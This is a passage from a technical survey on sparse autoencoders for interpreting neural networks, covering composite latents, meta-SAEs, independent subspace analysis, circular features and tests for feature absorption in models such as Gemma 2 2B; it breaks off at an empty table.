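Testing every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity served as a shortcut. In GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every direction in the narrower dictionary.

One novel latent in the dictionary of width 1,536 fires on "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the dictionary of width 768 have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. When this latent is active, the narrower dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider dictionary's error is 0.29 higher. The narrower dictionary is therefore missing something, not just describing it more coarsely.

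Leask and colleagues used stitching to go from a dictionary of width 768 to one of width 12,288 in four stages. Adding novel latents raised L0, while swapping groups of reconstruction latents lowered it on average, and both steps improved the reconstruction. Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the narrower dictionary. Each of these looks like a combination of several latents, as with "blue square", which is the reverse of splitting.

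### Taking decoder directions apart

Their second method is the meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder instead of on a network's activations. If a "blue square" latent points along a_blue + a_square, a meta-SAE can reconstruct its direction from a "blue" meta-latent and a "square" meta-latent. The meta-SAE must be much narrower than the original dictionary, or it could give every direction its own meta-latent.

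Leask and colleagues represented 49,152 decoder directions with 2,304 meta-latents, using an average of four per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check such decompositions, they gave a language model descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the matching latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

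The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that narrow dictionaries are incomplete, that the latents of wide ones are often not atomic, and that no single width gives canonical units. They recommend choosing the width to suit the task. They leave open whether canonical units exist, and their experiments did not include the largest dictionaries. The section on size and sparsity examines the opposing claim, that combinations resolve into stable units at larger widths.

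The evidence that latents share components is strong, but it has more than one explanation. An absorbed "capital" latent would also decompose into parts, even though the two concepts are nested. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Suppose the network represents Einstein as the sum of "scientist", "German" and a third direction used only for Einstein, all perpendicular and equally long. The two shared directions would account for two thirds of the squared length, and the remaining third would be specific to Einstein. An average of 55% is low enough for latents to have such components of their own.

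The shift ambiguity also applies to meta-SAEs. Each of the nine composite directions for coloured shapes contains one colour and one shape in fixed proportion, so the data identify only the differences between colours and between shapes. A meta-latent labelled "blue" may therefore include part of every shape.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an autoencoder and a meta-SAE together, penalising the autoencoder for decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and raised a score for how accurately written descriptions fit the latents from 0.230 to 0.248, but it also increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. A stronger penalty made the correlations worse and raised the error by 13% to 20%.

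Levinson's examples don't show composites breaking up into their parts, though. A single latent for the word "too" was replaced by two narrower ones, for "too hot" and "me too". Breaking up "Einstein" would require broader latents, such as "scientist", to replace it. Levinson also concedes that "Einstein" may be a good use of a latent.

### When a combination has its own direction

A network may benefit from representing a combination separately. Trager, Perera and colleagues mention "green house", which can mean a house painted green or a glass building for plants. A network that represented the phrase only as "green" plus "house" would miss the second meaning, so a composite latent could be the right description.

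One can test for such a direction without knowing the colour and shape directions. Compute

I = x(blue square) − x(blue circle) − x(red square) + x(red circle),

where each x is the average activation for that combination in otherwise matched contexts. If the activations are sums of a colour and a shape, everything cancels and I is zero. If the network adds an extra vector e for blue squares only, I equals e. The shift v cancels as well, so the data identify I even when they don't identify a_blue or a_square.

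*Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this calculation to any number of attributes. It splits an embedding into an average, a part for each attribute and interaction terms for groups of attributes. For the words "woman", "man", "queen" and "king", the interaction term is zero exactly when woman − man = queen − king, the pattern of word analogies.

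A nonzero I doesn't show which of the four combinations is exceptional, because an extra e on blue squares gives the same I as an extra e on red circles. With three colours and three shapes, there are nine comparisons of four combinations, and if only the four that involve blue squares are nonzero, blue squares are the exception. I is also nonzero if blue is merely weaker on squares than on circles, but it is then a multiple of a_blue rather than a new direction.

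In language models, the latents active on a combination of concepts are not simply the union of the latents for each concept. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding the adjective typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents, and further adjectives switched off more. If the latents were factors, the adjective should have added latents for "yellow" and kept those for "shovel".

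Composite latents would produce this pattern, because a "yellow shovel" latent would replace the "shovel" latent. But the network may also process a noun differently once it has an adjective. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the network's computation. Bolik and colleagues found similar losses in dictionaries designed to reduce absorption, so absorption probably isn't the whole explanation.

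### What causal tests can decide

A network can have a separate direction for blue squares without using it. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* gives a condition for when an interaction term affects predictions at a network's last layer, where each possible output has a vector, and a higher inner product between that vector and the activation makes the output more likely. An interaction term changes the relative probability of two outputs only if it has a component along the difference between their vectors, so a term perpendicular to all such differences has no effect on the predictions.

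At earlier layers, one has to edit the activation and observe the result. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) argues that no score computed only from observed activations and outputs, such as a correlation or a linear probe coefficient, determines the effect of an edit. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that the same edit can have different effects in different contexts, sometimes the opposite of the intended one.

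Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested whether the effects of several latents add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one position and removed different subsets of them from the activation, keeping everything else fixed. They then measured a behaviour, such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. Their main measure is the share of the variation in behaviour that the sum of the latents' individual effects does not explain.

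The latents left less variation unexplained than random rotations of the same 16 contributions, which span the same space and have the same sum. This held in all 18 combinations of three models and six behaviours. For verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the typical unexplained share was 2% for the latents and 12% for the rotations. Including interactions between pairs of latents improved the predictions further in every case.

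Latents' effects added up much less well when a model was steered by adding 16 latents' directions to its activations. On a test of general knowledge and reasoning, individual effects left about 64% of the variation in the response unexplained, and including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39%. Knowing what each latent does alone may therefore not be enough to predict what they do together.

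These results show that learned latents are better units than random mixtures, but they don't show that each latent is a single concept. Ma and colleagues prove that the effects of edits add exactly if the rest of the network responds linearly to them. This holds for any set of directions, including composites and shifted colours. A composite can also make a dictionary look more additive. If the network responds to blue squares differently from the sum of its responses to blue and to square, separate latents for the two factors will show an interaction that a single "blue square" latent will hide.

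A more direct test uses the same four combinations as before. Let g be a measure of behaviour, and compute

G = g(blue square) − g(blue circle) − g(red square) + g(red circle)

by inserting each activation into the same prompt. Swapping whole combinations avoids the need to remove "blue" on its own, which the shift makes ambiguous. Together, I and G separate four possibilities.

| I, from activations | G, from behaviour | Interpretation |
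|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The layer stores colour and shape as a sum, and they affect this behaviour separately |
| Zero | Nonzero | The layer stores them as a sum, but later layers respond to the combination |
| Nonzero | Zero | The combination has an extra component, with no visible joint effect on this behaviour |
| Nonzero | Nonzero | The combination has an extra component, which may or may not cause the joint effect |

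To help settle the last case, one can also replace the activation for a blue square with x(blue circle) + x(red square) − x(red circle), which removes the extra component I and leaves the rest intact. If the behaviour changes, the network uses I, and a latent for blue squares captures something that separate colour and shape latents would miss. If the behaviour stays the same, later layers produce the joint effect from the separate parts.

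The answer depends on how one measures behaviour. Suppose "blue" and "square" each double the odds of some output. Their effects add exactly in log-odds, so G is zero on that scale, but it can be nonzero when behaviour is measured as a probability.

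## Recovering dependent concepts as a group

The data may determine the subspace that a concept shares with related concepts even when they cannot determine the concept's own direction. Independent subspace analysis is a method for recovering such subspaces, which is a weaker result than recovering each direction. It divides the sources into groups and assumes that the groups are independent of one another, but sources within a group can depend on each other in any way. "City" and "capital" would form one group, and the method would return the plane they span instead of a direction for each.

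The idea goes back to Cardoso (1998). *Multidimensional independent component analysis* observed that ordinary independent component analysis identifies one-dimensional subspaces, since the length and sign of each direction are arbitrary. Some of the subspaces can therefore have more dimensions. Cardoso's example was recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, explains that researchers model the heart as a rotating electric dipole, so one heart can produce several dependent signals in recordings from a pregnant woman.

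Cardoso did not prove that the groups are unique, and later proofs covered only groups of equal size. Theis, in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), dropped that restriction.

### Irreducible groups

Putting every source into a single group always satisfies the independence assumption, so the groups must be restricted further. Theis requires each group to be irreducible, meaning that no invertible linear change of its coordinates splits it into two independent parts.

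"City" and "capital" pass this test. If every active source has strength 1, the pair takes only three values: neither, city alone, and both. Two independent coordinates that each take at least two values would produce at least four combinations, so no change of coordinates can make the pair independent. "Dog" and "bird" also pass, because they never occur together and so take only three values.

"Rain" and "umbrella" occur in all four combinations, which form the corners of a parallelogram. The only coordinates that could be independent run along its sides, but those are the original sources, which are correlated. This pair is therefore also irreducible, so independent subspace analysis can leave its two directions unresolved even when the supports are varied enough to identify both from the data.

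### What the uniqueness theorem fixes

The theorem assumes x = As with a square, invertible A and sources of finite variance. If no group contains an independent Gaussian part, the division into irreducible groups is unique. Theis proved this in outline, and Gutch and Theis sketched a proof for groups of any size in *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007). Three things remain free:

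- the order of groups that have the same dimension,
- any invertible linear change of coordinates inside a group,
- any invertible linear change inside the Gaussian part, if there is one.

The Gaussian part contains all the independent Gaussian sources. Its subspace is unique, but the directions of the individual sources within it are not, as with the round cloud in the first section.

Suppose that the activations have three dimensions and contain "city", "capital" and a third concept, "question", which is active on text that asks something and is independent of the other two. The theorem fixes the line along a_question and the plane that contains a_city and a_capital. Inside the plane, it allows the two directions to become

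(a_city, a_capital)M

for any invertible 2 × 2 matrix M. Two of the four numbers in M only set lengths. The other two turn each direction to any angle, as long as the two don't coincide. The weaker condition of pairwise mean independence would not help here, because nested concepts violate it.

Theis tested three standard component analysis algorithms on data of this form, with one irreducible pair and one single source. In 100 runs, none recovered the original mixing matrix. Two of the three still found the correct plane and line, with the outputs in an arbitrary order.

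### Finding the groups

The usual procedure starts with whitening, which makes the groups' subspaces perpendicular to one another because sources in different groups are uncorrelated. Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz note in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* that if the coordinates inside a group are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, the only freedom left inside the group is a rotation or reflection. The original "city" and "capital" sources can't both be among these coordinates, because their correlation is 0.44.

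One way to continue is joint block diagonalization:

1. Choose two coordinates k and l of the whitened data, and arrange the fourth-order cumulants κᵢⱼₖₗ for all i and j in a matrix. Each choice of k and l gives one matrix.
2. Look for a single rotation that makes all of these matrices block-diagonal. In the right coordinates, every cumulant that links two groups is zero, so the nonzero entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal.
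3. Read the groups off the blocks. For the example above, there would be one 2 × 2 block and one single entry.

Several matrices are necessary because the eigenvectors of any one symmetric matrix make it fully diagonal, whatever the groups are.

Third-order cumulants can also be enough. Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, used computer algebra to find every rotation or reflection that could preserve the pattern of zeros for one pair and one single source. Some break the grouping by putting a direction from the pair's plane in the place of the single source. These preserve the zeros only if the pair's own third-order cumulants look like those of two independent sources. That never happens for a pair with just three combinations of values, such as "city" and "capital" at strength 1. For two pairs, they constructed special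 third-order cumulants that do allow the groups to mix.

A shortcut for step 2 is to run ordinary joint diagonalization and then reorder its outputs. This method minimizes all off-diagonal entries, even those within a group. Abed-Meraim and Belouchrani conjectured in 2004 that its solutions are already block-diagonal, apart from the order of the coordinates. Theis adopted this idea and proved part of the conjecture, namely that a block-diagonal solution with the best possible diagonalization inside each block is a local optimum of ordinary joint diagonalization. There may also be other local optima. In a noisy test with 40 dimensions and 100 matrices, the shortcut recovered all ten groups, whose sizes ranged from one to six. In another test, which estimated the cumulants from 10,000 samples, it split one of the two-dimensional groups in two.

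### Component analysis followed by grouping

The other route is to run ordinary component analysis on the data and then group the outputs that depend on one another. Szabó and colleagues proved that this works if the coordinates u₁, …, u_d of each group satisfy

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

for all weights with w₁² + … + w_d² = 1. Here H is the differential entropy, a measure of how spread out a continuous variable is. Component analysis looks for the rotation whose outputs have the smallest total entropy. Under this condition, blending coordinates cannot lower the total, so the original coordinates are among the optimal solutions. Szabó and colleagues give three cases where the condition holds:

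- The group's density is constant on ellipses, or on ellipsoids in higher dimensions.
- The group has two dimensions, and turning it by 90 degrees leaves its distribution unchanged.
- The group has two dimensions, and its sources satisfy a certain criterion of weak dependence.

"City" and "capital" meet none of these conditions. Their distribution lacks the symmetry, and a source that is exactly zero on 95% of inputs has no density, so the entropies in the inequality are not finite. Póczos, Szabó and colleagues acknowledge in *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* that no proof exists for general sources, although many algorithms use this route successfully. For Gaussian sources whose variances change from one stretch of data to the next, Lahat derived formulas for the error of both routes and proved that analysis followed by grouping is not optimal.

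The analyst rarely knows the group sizes. In *Independent Subspace Analysis can Cope with the 'Curse of Dimensionality'*, Szabó and Lőrincz (2007) link two outputs when correlations between their cosines exceed a threshold, and group the linked outputs. They tested this on mixtures of six three-dimensional or ten two-dimensional groups. With 20,000 samples, the error was below 1%, where 100% is the worst possible. However, they had chosen good thresholds, and among the thresholds that gave the best result, the largest was only about two to five times the smallest.

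Póczos and colleagues instead measure the mutual information between each pair of outputs and cluster the resulting network so that most of the dependence falls inside the clusters. When they asked for four groups from 4,800 computer-generated faces, the groups corresponded mostly to mouths, eyebrows, eyes and facial profiles.

Testing sources in pairs can miss a dependent group. Let two independent sources each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let a third be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so pairwise tests detect no dependence. But any two together determine the third, so the three form one irreducible group.

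### What sparsity adds inside a group

The uniqueness theorem treats all invertible changes inside a group as equivalent because it uses only independence. Sparsity provides more information. Once the analysis has found the plane of "city" and "capital", an analyst can plot each input's position in it:

- 95% of inputs mention no city, and all of them fall on a single point.
- 4% mention a city that is not a capital. They lie on one ray that starts at that point.
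- 1% mention a capital, and these inputs lie off the ray.

The ray points along a_city. A change of coordinates can turn or stretch the ray, but the result is still a ray, so the parent's direction is identifiable. The capital direction is still determined only up to adding a multiple λ of a_city. Sparsity and non-negative strengths reduce the four free numbers in M to λ and two lengths.

"Rain" and "umbrella" each have a ray, because each sometimes occurs alone, whereas a pair that always occurs together in varying proportions has none.

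Noise matters more for the rays with fewer inputs. In a million inputs, 40,000 would lie on the city ray but only 100 on the umbrella ray.

### When everything joins one group

Neural networks violate the assumption that A is square. Theis's definition still applies to any activations with finite variance, but the whole activation space may be a single irreducible group under that definition.

If three independent, non-Gaussian sources have directions that lie in one plane, and no two of those directions are parallel, the plane cannot be split into two independent coordinates. Each coordinate would be a weighted sum of the three sources. Garrote-López and Stephenson recount a classical theorem by Darmois and Skitovich that two such sums can be independent only if every source that appears in both is Gaussian. Each of the three sources would therefore appear in only one sum, and its direction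 would lie along one of the two axes. Two of the directions would then have to share an axis, which is impossible because no two are parallel.

The same argument works in d dimensions if there are more than d independent sources and any d of their directions are linearly independent. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so if even 513 of their latents matched independent sources whose directions met this condition, independent subspace analysis would return the whole space.

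Intersecting supports, as in the section on identification theorems, can still isolate the plane of "city" and "capital" in this setting, because the argument requires neither independence nor a square A. A claim to have found a group in a network in superposition should therefore be based on varied supports.

Weak dependence causes a separate problem, because the theorem treats it the same as strong dependence. Capitals are cities, cities appear in weather reports, and weather reports mention umbrellas. These links put "capital" and "umbrella" in one group, even if the two are independent of each other. Garrote-López and Stephenson represent such cases as a graph with a link between every two dependent sources. In a chain of three, the sources at the ends are independent, but the third-order cumulant of all three is generally not zero. Some other cumulants are still zero and might help identify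 more than the group as a whole, but Garrote-López and Stephenson have only partial results on this.

If each concept depends on an average of three others, chosen at random, about 94% of a large set of concepts fall into one group. With more data, a method that links every detectable dependence joins even more concepts. Chance correlations between unrelated outputs shrink from about 0.01 with 10,000 inputs to about 0.00003 with a billion, so weaker dependences become detectable. Getting smaller groups requires ignoring weak links, and the uniqueness theorem does not cover the resulting groups.

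### Multidimensional features in language models

Some concepts seem to need several dimensions for a different reason. A language model may represent the days of the week as points on a circle, where neither coordinate has a meaning of its own. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define such features through their own version of irreducibility. They call a feature reducible if a rotation and a shift split it into parts a and b that satisfy one of two conditions:

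- *Separable.* The parts a and b are independent.
- *Mixture.* On a fraction w of inputs b is exactly zero, and on the rest it is not.

Engels and colleagues consider only inputs on which the feature is active, whereas independent subspace analysis uses all inputs. This difference changes the result even for the first condition. They suggest latitude and longitude as a separable example, because the two may be independent among the places that a text mentions. But both are zero when the text mentions no place, so over all inputs they are dependent and form an irreducible group.

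The mixture condition also splits groups that independent subspace analysis keeps together, such as breeds of dog. Whether it splits "city" and "capital" depends on whether one uses its formula or its verbal description. Under the formula, the pair is reducible, because the part perpendicular to a_city is zero on the 80% of cities that are not capitals. But Engels and colleagues also describe a mixture as two features that are never active together, which does not fit a nested pair.

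Taken literally, the formula applies even to the weekdays, because a line through two of the seven points contains some of the data. Engels and colleagues therefore measure the degree of mixture by the largest share of active inputs that lie in a thin band around a line. For seven equally common days on a regular heptagon, this share is 2/7 (about 29%). For "city" and "capital" with varying strengths, it is at least 80%. A second index measures how much dependence remains between the two coordinates after the rotation that minimizes it.

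They found candidates by clustering the latents of existing autoencoders by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They then reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time and computed both indices. Among 1,000 clusters in GPT-2, those for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, and all three showed circles. It is unclear why few other clusters were interpretable.

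The circles also affect what larger models do. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, moving the activation to another day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane they found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the weekdays. When they applied each plane at layer 6, the one from the latents still worked, but the other had almost no effect.

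### Why one group can fill many latents

A dictionary could represent a circle with three directions 120 degrees apart, using at most two of them on each input. But if only one latent can be active at a time, n evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to sin(π/n) times the radius. Keeping the error to 10% takes 32 latents, and keeping it to 1% takes 315. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that if fewer latents can be active than the feature has dimensions, the number of latents required grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks.

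Sparsity may favour many latents even when a few would be enough. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found in experiments that autoencoders could slightly lower their loss by covering a circle with more latents, each active less often.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent such a curved feature. In capture, a small fixed set of latents spans the feature's subspace. In shattering, each latent covers a different section of the feature. In dilution, many latents overlap and no small set is enough. They trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and found dilution. Reconstruction kept improving as they added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions each feature occupied.

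Training runs may disagree partly because they divide the same circle at different points. Two such runs can share no latents even though each run's latents span the same plane. Comparing the subspaces would reveal this agreement, which matching latents one by one would miss.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove that an ideal sparse encoder captures a k-dimensional subspace if k latents span it, reconstruction is good, and all cosine similarities between decoder directions are below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a plane (k = 2), the limit is 1/3. A dictionary that has absorbed "city" into "capital" exceeds this limit because its directions for the two concepts have a similarity of 0.71.

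### Grouping latents after training

Recovering a group from a trained dictionary means deciding which latents belong together. The three exact dictionaries for "Lyon" and "Paris" show how much the choice of measure matters. Their latents span the same plane, but similarity and joint activity give different answers:

| Dictionary | Cosine similarity of the two latents | Active on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
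| λ = 0 (true) | 0 | Both |
| λ = 1 | −0.71 | Both |
| λ = −1 (absorbed) | 0.71 | Capital only |

Clustering by similarity, as Engels and colleagues do, would join the two latents only in the absorbed dictionary, while grouping latents that fire together would join them only in the other two dictionaries.

Bhalla and colleagues use a measure that covers both cases. They record whether each latent is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

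p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The numbers hᵢ account for how often each latent fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after taking the others into account. It is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. A strong coupling of either sign suggests a group. Because the model separates direct links from indirect ones, it also reduces the problem of long chains. For example, "capital" and "umbrella" need not have a coupling just because they are linked through "city" and "rain".

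For two latents alone, the coupling is

J = ¼ ln(p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁)),

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs on which both fire, p₁₀ the share on which only the first does, and so on. If "city" and "capital" latents follow their sources, p₀₁ is zero and J is infinitely positive. After full absorption p₁₁ is zero and J is infinitely negative. The sign therefore shows how the dictionary represents the pair.

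In a test on only nine latents, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, couplings grouped the latents correctly. So did the simpler measure of how often one latent fires given that another does, but cosine similarity failed. When applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the coupling method also found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements.

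A strong coupling does not mean that two latents represent one multidimensional concept. With the frequencies used earlier, "rain" and "umbrella" have a coupling of about 1.9, yet each has its own identifiable direction. Negative couplings are even less specific, since latents for two unrelated words exclude each other because a token cannot be both words.

Exclusion between rare latents is also hard to detect. If an absorbed "city" latent fires on 4% of tokens and a "capital" latent fires on 1%, they would overlap by chance on about four tokens in 10,000. Finding no overlap in 10,000 tokens is therefore weak evidence of a link. Finding none in a million tokens would be much stronger evidence, because about 400 overlaps would be expected by chance.

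## Testing a trained dictionary for absorbed directions

A strong link between two latents suggests that their concepts are related, but it does not show whether a child's latent has taken over its parent's direction. Testing for this absorption requires independent labels for when the parent concept is present, which spelling provides. Every token for the word "short" starts with S, so "short" is a child of the concept "starts with S", which has thousands of children and error-free labels.

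### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google. They used autoencoders with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 from Gemma Scope, a public collection for that model. Their prompts contained a few solved examples and ended in a line such as "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activation on the token "dog".

The first step is to train a linear probe for each letter. The probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activation's entries to predict whether the token starts with that letter. Chanin and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the rest. A successful probe shows that the activation contains information about the first letter, so missing information can't explain why a latent doesn't activate. The probe's weights also give an estimate of the parent's direction.

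The next step is to choose the latent whose encoder vector is most similar to the probe. Chanin and colleagues found that usually one latent, or at most a few, stood out. They scored each choice by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (how often the latent is right when it fires) and recall (how many of the letter's tokens it fires on). No autoencoder scored as well as the probes. At a low L0, the latents were precise but missed many tokens, while at a high L0 they caught most tokens but also fired on wrong ones. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, although the best L0 differed between letters.

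The encoder's form does not explain this gap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one ReLU latent can pick out a concept perfectly if and only if a single flat boundary separates the concept's inputs from all others. A linear probe also uses a flat boundary, so a suitable latent could succeed wherever a probe does.

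### Telling splitting from absorption

A latent may miss tokens because another latent covers them. In one layer 0 dictionary, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with an uppercase L. This is splitting, and it does little harm because an analyst can find both latents and use them together.

Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with k-sparse probes, which are classifiers that use only k latents. They train a probe on all latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, keep the k latents with the largest weights, and train a new probe on only those. They then increase k by one at a time, and count an added latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one by less than 0.01. Tokens that all the chosen latents miss are candidates for absorption.

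### Why latent 6510 is silent on "short"

In one layer 3 dictionary with a width of 16,000 and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on that token instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of that for latent 6510. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the tokens that activate it, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 does.

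Chanin and colleagues ran two ablations to test whether the model uses this small component. Ablating a latent means setting its activation to zero and observing how the output changes. They measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25 letters. They also added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to the activation, so that only the ablation could change the output.

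- *Ablating the whole latent.* Without latent 1085, the measure fell by more than 6. No other latent had an effect of even 0.5.
- *Ablating everything except the S component.* They removed the probe direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect.

The model therefore depends on the S component of latent 1085 when it spells "short". The activations alone could not show this. The labels establish that "short" starts with S, and the ablations show that the model uses the same direction for "short" as for other S words. Together, the labels and ablations support treating "starts with S" as a separate source that "short" shares with those words.

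### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general measure:

1. Find the k latents that together track the letter.
2. Collect the tokens on which all k are silent but the probe is correct. If there are more than 200 for a letter, take a random 200 and estimate the total from them.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these tokens, using a faster approximation called integrated gradients.
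4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of the letter's tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The similarity threshold is only a rough filter, and the ablation is harder to pass. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so about one random direction in nine would have a similarity above 0.025 with a given probe.

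Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption rates were higher in dictionaries that were wider or had a lower L0. The rate showed no clear pattern across layers 0 to 17 and varied widely between letters. They also found absorption in autoencoders they trained on early layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, with both L1 penalties and TopK. The trend with L0 fits the earlier argument that sparsity favours absorption, and a wider dictionary can hold more latents that each stand for one word.

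These rates probably understate the problem, because the measure only counts a token if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. If two latents each carry half of the S direction on some token, neither has a much larger effect than the other, so the measure doesn't count that token. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because around layer 18 the model moves information about the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer. Ablating latents at the word's position in later layers therefore has little effect.

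Absorption may also limit how well an analyst can edit a model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. In layers 7 to 9, edits using the best dictionaries often succeeded, but they changed the answer completely for some tokens and not at all for others. We would expect such failures if other latents still carried the true letter.

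### Replacing ablation with a contribution

An alternative is to measure how much each latent contributes along the probe direction. If p is the probe's weight vector, latent i's share of the parent concept on input x is

fᵢ(x)(dᵢ·p) / (x·p).

According to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025), SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, adopted this approach because it gives more consistent results across layers. It also requires less computation, but it no longer shows that the model uses the direction.

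*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports two scores of this kind and extends the test from first letters to families of concepts. Full absorption occurs when all main latents are inactive and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the projection. Fractional absorption measures how much of the projection other latents supply when the main latents don't supply all of it. The table shows both scores for "Paris", assuming perpendicular directions, strengths of 1 and a probe that points exactly along a_city.

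| Degree of absorption μ | Share from the city latent | Share from the capital latent | Full absorption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | No |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | No |
| 0.78 | 22% | 78% | No |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | Yes |

In the third row, the capital latent has absorbed most of the city direction, but a test for full absorption would miss it. Chanin and colleagues found this degree of absorption in their toy experiment with varying strengths.

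Both scores depend on the probe, which may capture more than the parent concept. For example, a simple probe might point from the average activation without a city to the average activation with one. If a fifth of the cities in the data are capitals, this probe points along a_city + 0.2a_capital. A correct capital latent then has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with the probe, eight times the usual threshold, and supplies 17% of the projection on "Paris". In the embassy reports from the first section, where perhaps 90% of the cities are capitals, it would supply 47%. The fractional score would report absorption where there is none. The full score would still be zero as long as the city latent fired, but if the city latent failed to fire for some other reason, the test would wrongly attribute the failure to absorption by the capital latent.

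This error is less likely with first letters because each letter covers thousands of words, so no single word has much influence on the probe. Covering so many words also makes first letters unusual as parent concepts, so absorption rates for spelling may not hold for other concepts.

### Parents and children without labels

Most concepts in a dictionary have no labels, so Chanin and colleagues suggest checking the weights for the mismatch between encoder and decoder that absorption requires. In the absorbed dictionary for "Paris", the two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but the city latent's encoder vector, a_city − a_capital, is perpendicular to the capital latent's decoder direction. In the true dictionary, both pairs of vectors are perpendicular. But an encoder must also cancel interference between any two concepts with similar directions, nested or not, so a pair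 of latents with this pattern is only a candidate for absorption.

Grandien and colleagues compared when latents fire and how strongly. They trained six types of autoencoder on three image encoders. CLIP learned from images with captions, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Gemma 4 E2B is a language model that also processes images. Nearly all the autoencoders had 6,144 latents, and in the evaluation they kept the 64 largest activations on each input.

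For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build a graph of parent and child latents and another 500,000 to evaluate it. They linked a parent latent to a child latent if the parent was active on at least 90% of the child's inputs, weighted by the child's activation. They ignored latents that fired on fewer than 20 images and removed very small groups, latents with too many children, and redundant links.

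Seven metrics then describe the graph:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | How similar a latent's images are to one another |
| Hierarchical abstractness | How often a child's images are more alike than its parent's |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the children of one parent are |
| Activation implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
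| Refinement frequency | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's activation rises with that of its strongest child |

On CLIP, the graphs differed greatly in size. The numbers are averages over three training runs.

| Autoencoder | Latents in the graph | Links | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
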